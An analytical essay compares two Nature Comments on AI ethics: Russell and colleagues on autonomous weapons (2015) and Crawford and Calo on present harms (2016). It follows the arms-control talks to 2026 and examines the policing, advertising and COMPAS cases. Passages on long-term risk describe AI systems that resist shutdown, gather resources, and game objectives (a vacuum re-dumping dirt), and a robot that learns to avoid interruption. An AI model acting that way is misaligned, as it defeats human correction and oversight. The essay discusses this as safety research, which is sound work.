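# Two early Nature Comments on AI ethics: Stuart Russell and colleagues (2015) and Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo (2016)

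## What did Nature publish in 2015 and 2016?

*Nature*, a weekly science journal based in London, publishes short opinion articles called Comments, which its editors commission from experts. A Comment reports no new experiments, unlike a research paper, and gives the views of the people who sign it, unlike an editorial. Two Comments from the mid-2010s discussed the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). *Robotics: Ethics of artificial intelligence* (2015) is a set of four essays. The first, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is about weapons that choose their own targets. In *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016), Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo complained that fears about future AI were drawing researchers away from the risks of systems already in use. People often read the two Comments as opposite sides of one dispute.

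Both Comments appeared while machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program derives its rules from data, was improving quickly. On one standard test of image recognition, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. These figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the White House report that prompted Crawford and Calo's Comment. Lenders, employers, doctors and judges had begun to rely on machine-learning programs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had also led newspapers to write about the danger from machines more intelligent than people.

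These developments raised different worries. "Present harms" here means damage done by AI systems already in use, such as biased risk scores or unexplained loan refusals. "Long-term risk" means danger from AI much more capable than that of 2015 and 2016, including loss of human control. Existential risk is the long-term risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Autonomous weapons fit neither category well, because they were mostly still to come in 2015 but do not require AI more intelligent than people.

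### The four essays of May 2015

The 2015 Comment appeared on 27 May and runs to four pages. Russell was professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook. He wrote that lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without human intervention, were feasible within years, so AI and robotics researchers had to decide whether to support or oppose them. He wanted the profession to debate the issue and take a position, as physicists had done over nuclear weapons. He considered silence a vote for building autonomous weapons.

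Sabine Hauert, a lecturer in robotics at the University of Bristol, wrote about how researchers speak to the public. Hyped headlines had annoyed some of her colleagues so much that they no longer talked to the press. Hauert thought this was a mistake because the public includes taxpayers, policy-makers, investors and people the technology might help. They heard a mostly one-sided discussion and worried that robots would take their jobs, feared that AI was an existential threat, and wondered whether governments should pass laws to control technology that did not yet exist. She wanted experts to join the discussion themselves, on social media and at meetings such as the World Economic Forum in Davos, and to engage with prominent commentators such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

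Hauert acknowledged that many researchers had never written a blog post or made a video, that an audience takes years to build, and that tenure committees seldom give credit for this work. Robohub, a website she had co-founded to connect roboticists with the public, offered training. She also wanted funders to count views and shares alongside citations. She compared a 1986 paper by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, which had been cited nearly 10,000 times in three decades, with a video of a robot from Brooks's company that drew more than 60,000 views in a month.

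Hauert's most concrete proposal was that AI and robotics organisations worldwide pool about 0.1 percent of their budgets to fund a joint outreach effort. Governments, institutes and industry bodies already paid for outreach, but each followed its own plan and reached few people. She did not say who would run the pool or how it would avoid becoming advertising for the field. She said she wanted balance and asked researchers to explain limitations too, but the work she cited to counter public fear was all beneficial: help for the elderly, better health care, safer jobs, and exploration of space and the oceans.

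Russ Altman, professor of bioengineering, genetics, medicine and computer science at Stanford University, expected a great deal from AI in medicine. Programs could find patterns across genetic data, health records and sensor readings, and use them to divide what doctors had thought was one disease into several, or to match patients to drugs. A doctor might look up a "virtual cohort" of past patients similar to the current one and see how each treatment had worked for them.

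One of Altman's two concerns was access to advanced decision systems. If only favoured groups or people who could pay benefited from them, AI would widen existing gaps in health care and create new ones. He called such a two-tier system unjust and said that governments, the people who develop the technology and those who support the research were all responsible for preventing it.

Altman's other concern was that most doctors and nurses would not accept a complicated treatment recommendation without a clear account of how the system had reached it. The better systems were often harder to explain. In a Bayesian analysis, which updates a probability as each piece of evidence comes in, a doctor can list the findings that moved the estimate. A deep-learning network passes data through many layers of simple units with adjustable settings, which does not produce such a list. A year later, the National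 Science and Technology Council described the same difficulty, writing that the decision procedure of such a model is known exactly but may involve too much information for anyone to interpret. Altman proposed that AI researchers work with doctors, nurses and patients to learn how they would use the systems and whether they would use them fairly.

Manuela Veloso, professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, described robots that ask people for help. For three years her team had shared its building with four "CoBots", wheeled robots with cameras, a screen and a basket. The robots escorted visitors and carried objects between rooms. They had no arms, so they could not open doors or press lift buttons, and they often failed to recognise an object or understand a spoken answer. Her team's solution, "symbiotic autonomy", was for a robot to do what it could alone and get help from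 a passer-by or the internet when it could not. The team was also testing ways for a robot to show its state, such as yellow lights when busy and green when free.

Veloso concluded that robots would complement people rather than replace them. The CoBots are weak evidence for such a broad forecast, because they worked in a university building among people used to robots, and a machine that needs help with doors today may not need it later. She is more convincing on the narrower point that a robot able to recognise its own limits and ask for help is useful well before it is fully capable.

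### Where Russell wrote about long-term risk

The 2015 Comment contains almost no warnings about superintelligence. Only Hauert mentioned existential threat, in passing, as a public fear that researchers should answer with balanced information. Veloso thought that robots might always have limits in perception, thought and action. Max Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute to reduce large-scale risks from technology, but in his notice for the institute, *AI Ethics in Nature* (2015), he described the Comment simply as four perspectives on AI ethics and singled out Russell's article on weapons.

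Russell did write about long-term risk elsewhere that year. In January he was the first signatory of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: An Open Letter* (2015), which nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* reprinted it. The letter calls for research to make AI beneficial as well as capable, and it mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence. The accompanying paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), sets out the proposed research in detail, sorted into short-term and long-term priorities.

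In the long-term half, Russell and colleagues noted that some researchers aim to build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and that few would say with great confidence that the chance of success is negligible. As a warning against such confidence, they recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. They compared a modest research budget to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down.

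Russell and colleagues described how a machine could do harm without malice. A system that picks whichever actions best complete its task may therefore avoid anything that would stop it from finishing, including being switched off or given a new task by its operators. It may also gather information and other resources that would help with almost any goal. The goal itself may be badly specified. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The example comes from the short-term half of the paper, but they expected failures of this kind to do more harm as systems grew more powerful. They proposed research on machines that learn human preferences by observing behaviour, and on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction or shutdown. They did not claim that runaway growth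 in machine intelligence was likely, and they quoted an earlier expert panel that had been sceptical of it but still wanted more research.

The short-term half covers autonomous weapons, privacy and liability for self-driving cars. It also warns that the inequality automation brings may fall disproportionately along lines of race, class and gender. Russell therefore classed autonomous weapons, the subject of his *Nature* essay, as a near-term problem. Calo signed the open letter, and Russell and colleagues cited two of his publications and thanked him for his feedback.

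### The White House workshops and report

A US government inquiry prompted the second Comment. In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced public workshops on AI, which it ran with universities and other partners.

| Date in 2016 | Place | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance |
| 7 June | Washington, D.C. | AI for social good |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and societal benefit |
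| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Safety and control |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts |

Crawford and Calo counted four workshops, as did the University of Washington's *UW to host first of four White House public workshops* (2016). The government's report lists five, adding a session at a summit for entrepreneurs in Palo Alto. Both had helped to organise the series. Calo, an assistant professor of law at the University of Washington, co-directed its Tech Policy Lab, which put on the Seattle workshop with the law school. Crawford spoke there. A principal researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, with posts at New York University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, she also co-chaired the New York workshop, "AI Now", with Meredith Whittaker of Google. According to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016), that event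 dealt with inequality, health, labour and ethics over the next five to ten years.

The report, written by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, came out on 12 October 2016. The committee did not expect AI with the full range of human abilities for at least decades. It described the fear that superintelligent machines might escape human control, but judged that this fear "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fear was justified. The committee thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, while also paying for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

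This ranking put present problems first. The report has several pages on fairness, including evidence of racial bias in a risk score that some judges used. Yet the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on long-term risk, also welcomed the report. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising" and highlighted the recommendation to invest in longer-term research.

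### What Crawford and Calo wrote, and whom they cited

Crawford and Calo's Comment was online by 13 October, the date of a Boing Boing post, *AI's blind spot* (2016), that reproduced a passage from it. The three-page print version followed on 20 October. Crawford and Calo argued that fears about the future impact of AI were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already used in places such as hospitals and courtrooms, and that there was no agreed way to assess the lasting effects of these systems on people. They called for "social-systems analysis", the study of an AI system's effects on all parties from conception through design and deployment to regulation, and asked funders to invest much more in it.

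Crawford and Calo do not mention Russell or his essay in their text or ten references. The 2015 Comment appears on their article's web page only in *Nature*'s own list of related links. They also do not mention autonomous weapons, although the White House report has a section on AI in weapon systems.

Crawford and Calo cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the idea that a highly intelligent system might come to rule or destroy humanity. They put this idea under "thought experiments", together with the puzzle of whom a self-driving car should hit, and said that such hypothetical cases had dominated public debate. They called thought experiments valuable but insufficient, and did not try to show that Bostrom was wrong. As an example of how companies react to outside scrutiny, they mentioned a "red button" that Google had proposed for halting an AI system, and cited a paper by Stuart Armstrong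 and Laurent Orseau. Bostrom had named the same paper in his submission to the White House inquiry, which MIRI excerpted, as progress on the long-term concern of how to keep a capable system from resisting interruption.

Of the 2015 essays, Altman's is the closest to Crawford and Calo's. He had already raised fairness and explanation, but as problems in medicine. He worried that poor patients would go without good AI, whereas Crawford and Calo were mainly concerned about institutions using bad AI on disadvantaged people. Altman also asked what a doctor needs to know before trusting a recommendation, while Crawford and Calo asked what the person affected by a decision has the power to find out. They contrasted wealthy investors, who have a right to understand the financial decisions made for them, with low-income loan applicants, who often never learn why a lender turned them down.

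## Was Russell right about autonomous weapons?

In April 2015, a month before his essay appeared, Russell gave expert testimony to diplomats in Geneva. They were discussing lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. The argument that Russell then put to his fellow researchers has five steps:

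1. Lethal autonomous weapons are feasible within years, because the components exist and only need combining.
2. The laws of war require judgements about necessity, discrimination and proportionality that current AI cannot make.
3. Without a treaty, an arms race will follow.
4. Physical limits such as range and speed, more than any weakness in the AI, will determine what the weapons can do. The likely endpoint is millions of small, agile weapons against which people have no defence.
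5. Researchers must therefore debate the matter in their professional societies and vote on it.

Russell cited work already under way as evidence that autonomous weapons were feasible. Self-driving cars could navigate streets, and a DeepMind program had learned to play video games. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding work on small aircraft that could fly fast through buildings without a pilot, and on teams of aircraft that could complete a strike after jamming cut them off from their commander. Russell did not count cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones as autonomous weapons, because people choose their targets.

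Russell's legal objection depends on the weakness of AI in 2015, while his forecast about large numbers of weapons assumes that AI will soon stop being the obstacle. If programs learn to tell soldiers from civilians reliably, the legal objection weakens and the danger from large numbers grows. Russell called the endpoint of the technology his overriding concern, so his argument does not fail if AI improves, but it would then depend on the forecast.

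### The law he cited

Russell attributed the three legal criteria to "the 1949 Geneva Convention". There are four 1949 conventions, which mostly protect people who are out of the fight or in enemy hands, such as the wounded, prisoners and civilians under occupation. The rules for conducting an attack are in the first Additional Protocol of 1977. Article 48 requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants. Article 51 forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Military necessity is older than these treaties. It appears in the Lieber Code of 1863, the Union army's rules for the American Civil War, and is part of the 1977 protocol's definition of a lawful target.

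He also dated the Martens Clause to 1977, but it first appeared in the preamble to a convention from the 1899 Hague peace conference. The 1977 protocol restates it in the wording that Russell quoted. Under the clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people in cases that no treaty covers. Russell wrote that it bans weapons that violate those principles, which is too strong, because lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself.

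These slips have some practical importance. Every state has joined the 1949 conventions, but the United States and Israel, two of the countries Russell named as leaders in the technology, have not ratified the 1977 protocol. But both accept discrimination and proportionality as customary law, so the legal step in Russell's argument still holds.

### The open letter and its critics

On 28 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute released *Autonomous Weapons: An Open Letter from AI & Robotics Researchers* at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Russell co-wrote it, and thousands of researchers signed it. The signatories called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, going further than the *Nature* essay, which had not spelled out a treaty. They argued that because such weapons, unlike nuclear arms, need no expensive or rare raw materials, they would become "the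 Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and dictators through the black market.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought such weapons might eventually spare civilians. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) he reasoned that a robot feels no fear or anger and does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has confirmed its target. Arkin cited a US Army survey in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating non-combatants. He favoured a moratorium until robots could meet the legal standard, and considered a permanent ban premature.

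Russell acknowledged this argument in his essay, but he worried that states will go to war more readily when their own soldiers face no immediate risk. The same worry appears in the open letter. Arkin compares the civilian deaths in a given battle when people fight it and when machines do, whereas Russell was concerned with how many attacks would take place and who could launch them. Both could be right, and nobody has the data to say which effect would be larger. Arkin's comparison also depends on machines that nobody had built in 2015.

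The day after the open letter came out, the *IEEE Spectrum* journalist Evan Ackerman argued against a ban in *We Should Not Ban "Killer Robots," and Here's Why* (2015). He wrote that no treaty could stop people from building armed robots, because the technology was cheap and had too many civilian uses, and that it would be better to work on making the robots behave ethically. Russell, Tegmark and the AI researcher Toby Walsh defended the ban within days in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015). The open letter had already cited the treaties on chemical, biological and blinding laser weapons as successes.

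Those treaties have not stopped every violator, but they have kept most states from stockpiling the weapons, which is what matters if the danger lies in mass production. Ackerman's objection is stronger on inspection. A chemical weapons programme needs particular materials and plants, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, so an inspector who finds a remotely piloted drone cannot be sure that it will not be made autonomous later.

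*Slaughterbots*, a short film that the Future of Life Institute made with Russell in 2017, shows swarms of tiny drones killing politicians and students. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, objected that the plot works only if governments mass-produce such drones, nobody has an effective defence, and terrorists can obtain them in bulk and coordinate a large attack. Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues answered in 2018 that autonomous weapons can become weapons of mass destruction because they need no individual supervision, so a few people could launch any number of them. This explains why autonomy matters, but it does not show that defences would fail or that governments would lose control of their stocks, which were Scharre's main doubts.

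### What counts as human control?

Russell observed in 2015 that almost all the CCW states wanted "meaningful human control" over a weapon's choice of targets and its attacks, but that nobody had settled what "meaningful" meant. The British campaign group Article 36 had introduced the phrase to the debate two years earlier. A strict reading requires a person to approve each target, while a looser one lets the weapon choose targets within an area, duration and target type set by a person. The US Defense Department instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each attack.

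States still had no agreed definition in November 2026, when the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to them in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to preserve such control. Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) reported a more definite request from Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, who wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. A rule against targeting people would be easier to apply than one that depends on the word "meaningful", though it would still allow a weapon to attack a vehicle with people inside.

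### What has happened on the battlefield

The best-known early case comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said the drone could attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish that any drone had chosen and killed a person by itself.

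The war in Ukraine has produced more evidence. In *AI weapons: Russia's war in Ukraine shows why the world must enact a ban* (*Nature*, 2023), Russell argued that the pressure of the conflict was bringing weapons that kill without human supervision closer. Jamming is a large part of that pressure, because a remotely piloted drone is usually lost when its radio link fails. That same year, a Ukrainian drone maker told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out some strikes without an operator, on a small scale. More often, the pilot picks the target and software guides the drone over the last stretch. Such a weapon falls outside Russell's definition because a person chose the target. Both armies also get around jamming by flying drones on long fibre-optic cables, which keep the pilot in control.

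By November 2026 activists were telling the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had been used "in some select instances" but not widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Inter Press Service's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) goes further, describing a growing deployment of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, the Middle East and African civil wars. Tegmark said in Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians", but he identified no incident. The activists' more cautious account fits the documented cases better, though outsiders can seldom tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person or a program chose its target.

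AI-assisted targeting, in which software proposes targets and a person approves them, is much more common. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked each target independently. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a blog summary of *Guardian* reporting, Israel and the United States have used AI-enabled systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. These cases don't fulfil Russell's prediction about weapons that select targets without human approval, but they show how little that approval may add when a person has only seconds to give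 it.

Russell's forecast about feasibility has held up well. Weapons of the kind he described were in at least limited use within about eight years, if the Ukrainian manufacturer's account is right. His legal claim is harder to judge in 2026. AI has become far better at recognising objects, but judging proportionality means weighing likely civilian deaths against the attack's value, which depends on the commander's wider plan. No government has published evidence of an autonomous weapon doing this reliably.

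An arms race is under way, and no treaty has restrained it. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Russell expected such a race, but its arrival doesn't prove that a treaty would have restrained it. Ackerman would have expected the race with or without a treaty.

Russell's forecast about numbers has proved half right. Ukraine alone made well over a million small attack drones in 2024, so cheap flying weapons do exist in the quantities he imagined, but people pilot nearly all of them. Defences have developed much as Scharre suggested, with soldiers jamming drones, hanging nets over roads and sending up interceptors, but the drones still kill many people. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region amounted to crimes against humanity.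 Those drones had human pilots, so keeping a person in control did not protect the victims. Arkin could take this as support for his doubts about human soldiers. Russell would draw a lesson about scale, because each of those attacks needed a pilot and an autonomous fleet would not.

### The votes that Russell asked for

Russell wanted debates at scientific meetings, study by ethics committees, position papers and then votes by society members. Some of this discussion took place. In December 2015 the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery printed a debate between Arkin and Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch, and the engineering society IEEE included autonomous weapons in its guidance on ethical design. But there is no public record that either body, or the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, asked its members to vote on the weapons.

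Researchers mostly expressed their views as individuals. More than a hundred founders of robotics and AI companies wrote to the UN in 2017, and in 2018 thousands of people pledged not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on such weapons. A vote might well have supported Russell's position. It probably would not have influenced governments, since the states that blocked a treaty in 2026 did so against the wishes of the UN secretary-general, the pope and the Red Cross.

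### The talks in Geneva

In 2015 Russell thought that the CCW might produce a treaty within a few years, as it had for blinding lasers in 1995. He reported that the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel considered a treaty unnecessary because their own weapons reviews already ensured compliance with international law. The CCW's member states created a formal group of experts in 2016 and adopted eleven non-binding principles in 2019, but could not agree at their 2021 review conference to open treaty negotiations. In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

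The next review conference, from 16 to 21 November 2026, was therefore the obvious occasion. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee proposed a slower schedule, with a draft by 2028. Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, described both plans in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) and noted that 163 countries had just voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

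Estimates of support at the conference vary. Farge reported for Reuters in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) that around 100 countries wanted binding rules. Edwards reported that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries for a binding instrument and about a dozen against. The campaign's count must include states outside the convention, which has 128 members.

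The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc. It largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which cites the *Guardian*. Other opponents of a treaty also held that existing law is sufficient. Russell had heard a similar argument in 2015. It has some merit, because the rules on discrimination and proportionality apply to any weapon. But those rules do not specify how much of the decision a commander may leave to a machine, which is the question the talks were meant to answer.

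Russia had taken a similar view of existing law in earlier sessions, but in November it relied mainly on procedure. It objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the talks continued informally. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text then weakened overnight. A "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Around 2 a.m. the draft still included a requirement for states to "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia rejected those words, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

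Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for the result. But diplomats quoted by the *Guardian* said that Russia had deliberately stalled, while the American delegates had looked for wording that everyone could accept. EU diplomats said that Israel, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

Under the final mandate, states are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of government experts is to report back in 2028. The Swiss chair of the conference called the mandate a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. It doesn't commit states to binding rules. A binding protocol is still possible, but Russia and the United States can veto it. Tegmark and other campaigners want willing states to negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia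 and the United States have not joined those treaties, and a treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably not bind them either.

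## Does Crawford and Calo's evidence support their proposal?

Crawford and Calo wrote about systems that hospitals, courts and police forces already used, so their argument, unlike Russell's, did not depend on a forecast. It relied on the claims that, in 2016, the usual ways of handling AI's social effects were inadequate and deployed systems were doing harm that a broader kind of study would detect.

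### The three existing responses

Crawford and Calo called the most common response "deploy and comply", in which a company releases a system, follows the law and industry practice, and fixes problems when people complain. Google changed its image-recognition program in 2015 after it labelled a black couple as gorillas. Facebook made an exception to its ban on pictures of naked children after an outcry over its removal of a famous photograph of a girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. These fixes help, but they come after the harm, and companies remain fairly free to test systems on the public without studying the long-term effects.

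The second response, "values in design", starts earlier. Designers ask the people likely to be affected by a product what they value, such as privacy, and build the product accordingly. Crawford and Calo wanted more of this, but they objected that it usually assumes somebody will build the system, so it gives a hospital or court little help in deciding whether to have one.

The third response was thought experiments. The puzzle of whom a self-driving car should hit is a version of the 1967 trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five workers to a track with one. Crawford and Calo replied that this puzzle doesn't help a city decide how safe such a car must be before it goes on the road, or whether the money would do more good if spent on public transport.

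These criticisms are reasonable, but the three headings leave out technical research on long-term safety, so one of the examples is misclassified. Crawford and Calo listed Google's "red button" under compliance, but the paper they cited for it, Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*, is mathematical theory. It describes a warehouse robot that earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Because the robot loses reward with each shutdown, it may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

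Orseau and Armstrong proved that one common learning method, Q-learning, can be interrupted repeatedly without picking up this bias in the long run, and that another, Sarsa, can too after a simple change. Orseau worked at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. They did not describe a Google product, and in part of their paper they respond to Bostrom's worry about agents that resist shutdown.

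### Social-systems analysis and the Chicago list

Crawford and Calo did not give their fourth approach, social-systems analysis, a fixed procedure. They explained it through cases, most fully through a Chicago police programme that predicted who would be involved in a shooting. Applied to Chicago, their questions run roughly as follows:

1. Whose history is in the data? The predictions came from arrest records, which depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who commits crimes.
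2. Whom should the analysts consult? Residents would describe how the police treat their neighbourhood, and the analysts would weigh the police data against these accounts and against the findings of courts and oversight committees.
3. Who bears the risks? Crawford and Calo asked whether the police used similar techniques to predict which officers were likely to commit misconduct or violence.
4. Who may question the result? People whom the program singles out would need to know when and how they could ask about it.
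5. Should the police have the system at all?

Crawford and Calo wrote that Chicago used "heat maps" to identify these people. But the study they cited, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood's *Predictions put into practice* (2016), evaluated a list of 426 named individuals. The mistake may come from the list's nickname, which was the "heat list" according to Chicago magazine. According to the BBC's *Gun crime tech 'failed to save lives' in Chicago*, software chose the 426 by counting how often they had been arrested alongside people who later became victims of gun crime, and their links to associates of homicide victims. The difference between a map and a list affects the analysis because police use a map to choose which neighbourhoods to patrol, and residents can be consulted as a group, while a list exposes particular people to police attention, and each of them would need a way to object.

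Saunders and colleagues matched people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and checked whether the city's homicide trend changed after the pilot began in 2013. Being on the list made no difference to the chance of being shot or killed, and the homicide trend did not change. But listed people were 2.88 times as likely as their matches to be arrested for a shooting. These findings are close to Crawford and Calo's summary that the predictions made certain people targets for the police without reducing crime.

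What went wrong is less clear. Saunders and colleagues suggested that some officers had used the list to find leads in unsolved shootings, so some of the extra arrests may have been correct. The prediction may also have been better than the response to it. Social workers were originally meant to reach people before any violence, according to Fortune (2016), but headquarters let each district commander decide what to do. Hollywood, citing a reviewer, told ABC7 Chicago that nobody should be surprised if simply handing out a list achieved little.

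The police kept developing the list and praised its accuracy, which outsiders could not check because the algorithm was secret. They stopped using it in 2019. In January 2020, the city's inspector general reported that the scores had been unreliable, officers had lacked training, and the models could count arrests against people even if no court had convicted them. Crawford and Calo's first and fourth questions might have exposed the problem with arrests before the launch. The Chicago case is their best evidence, despite the mistake about maps.

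### Search advertisements

Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, collected the full names of 2,184 real people whose first names earlier research had linked to black or white babies. In autumn 2012 she searched for each name on google.com and on reuters.com, a news site that carried advertisements supplied by Google. Many of the advertisements came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. Some had neutral wording, while others put "Arrested?" after the person's name, whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone with that name.

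On reuters.com, 60 percent of Instant Checkmate's advertisements for black-identifying names contained the word "arrest", compared with 48 percent for white-identifying names, a relative difference of 25 percent. Crawford and Calo misreported this as a 25 percent greater likelihood that a Google search for a black-identifying first name would bring up an advertisement for a criminal-records search. The Reuters figure compares the wording of one company's advertisements, not how often they appeared.

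Sweeney's results for Google's own site would have given Crawford and Calo a more striking example. On that site, 92 percent of the company's advertisements for black-identifying names suggested an arrest, against 80 percent for white-identifying names. The advertisements also appeared much more often for black-identifying names (366 times for 835 names) than for white-identifying names (66 times for 1,349 names). Sweeney did not establish the cause of these differences.

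She did not establish why the wording differed either. Instant Checkmate might have supplied different text for different names, although the company said it had given Google the same text for groups of last names. Or Google's system, which learns to show whichever version people click most, might have picked up its users' prejudices. These explanations call for different remedies, and an outsider who sees only the advertisements cannot tell them apart. The case therefore supports Crawford and Calo's demand for a study of the whole system, but such a study would need access to company records, and they did not say how researchers would get it.

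### Reoffending scores

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where courts mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial, and checked whether 7,214 defendants were arrested again within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

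Among defendants who were not arrested again, the program had flagged 45 percent of the black defendants and 23 percent of the white ones. These false positive rates justify Crawford and Calo's phrase "almost twice as likely" for one product in one county, but not for such algorithms in general. The program made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, rating 48 percent of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28 percent of black reoffenders.

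Northpointe replied in July 2016 that the scores were fair because they meant the same thing for both groups. Of the defendants the program flagged, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again, so a judge could read a score the same way regardless of race. ProPublica answered that things looked very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals. Crawford and Calo reported ProPublica's finding three months later without mentioning Northpointe's reply.

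Both sides had their numbers right, as a formula that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in the same month as the Comment makes clear. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. Let PPV be the precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR the miss rate, the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag. Then:

False positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

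To see where this comes from, suppose a program has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A reoffends and only 40 percent of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| Others flagged, given 60% precision | 217 | 173 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
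| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The program is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders, but a person in group A who would not reoffend is much more likely to be flagged. Group A has more reoffenders, so the program flags more people in it. Because its precision is the same in both groups, it also wrongly flags more people in group A, where fewer people would not reoffend.

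In ProPublica's data, the base rates were about 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If the miss rate had been 37 percent in both groups, as it was overall, the formula would give false positive rates of 39 and 28 percent. This difference is about half the gap ProPublica found. The rest comes from the unequal miss rates, which tend to arise when a court applies one cut-off to groups with different spreads of scores. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the reporters built their data. The error raised the overall reoffending rate from 36 to 45 percent but hardly changed the false positive and miss rates.

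The formula settles the mathematical part of the dispute by showing that, when base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot have equal precision, miss rates and false positive rates in both groups. A court could equalise the false positive rates by using a different cut-off for each race, but would then treat two people with the same score differently.

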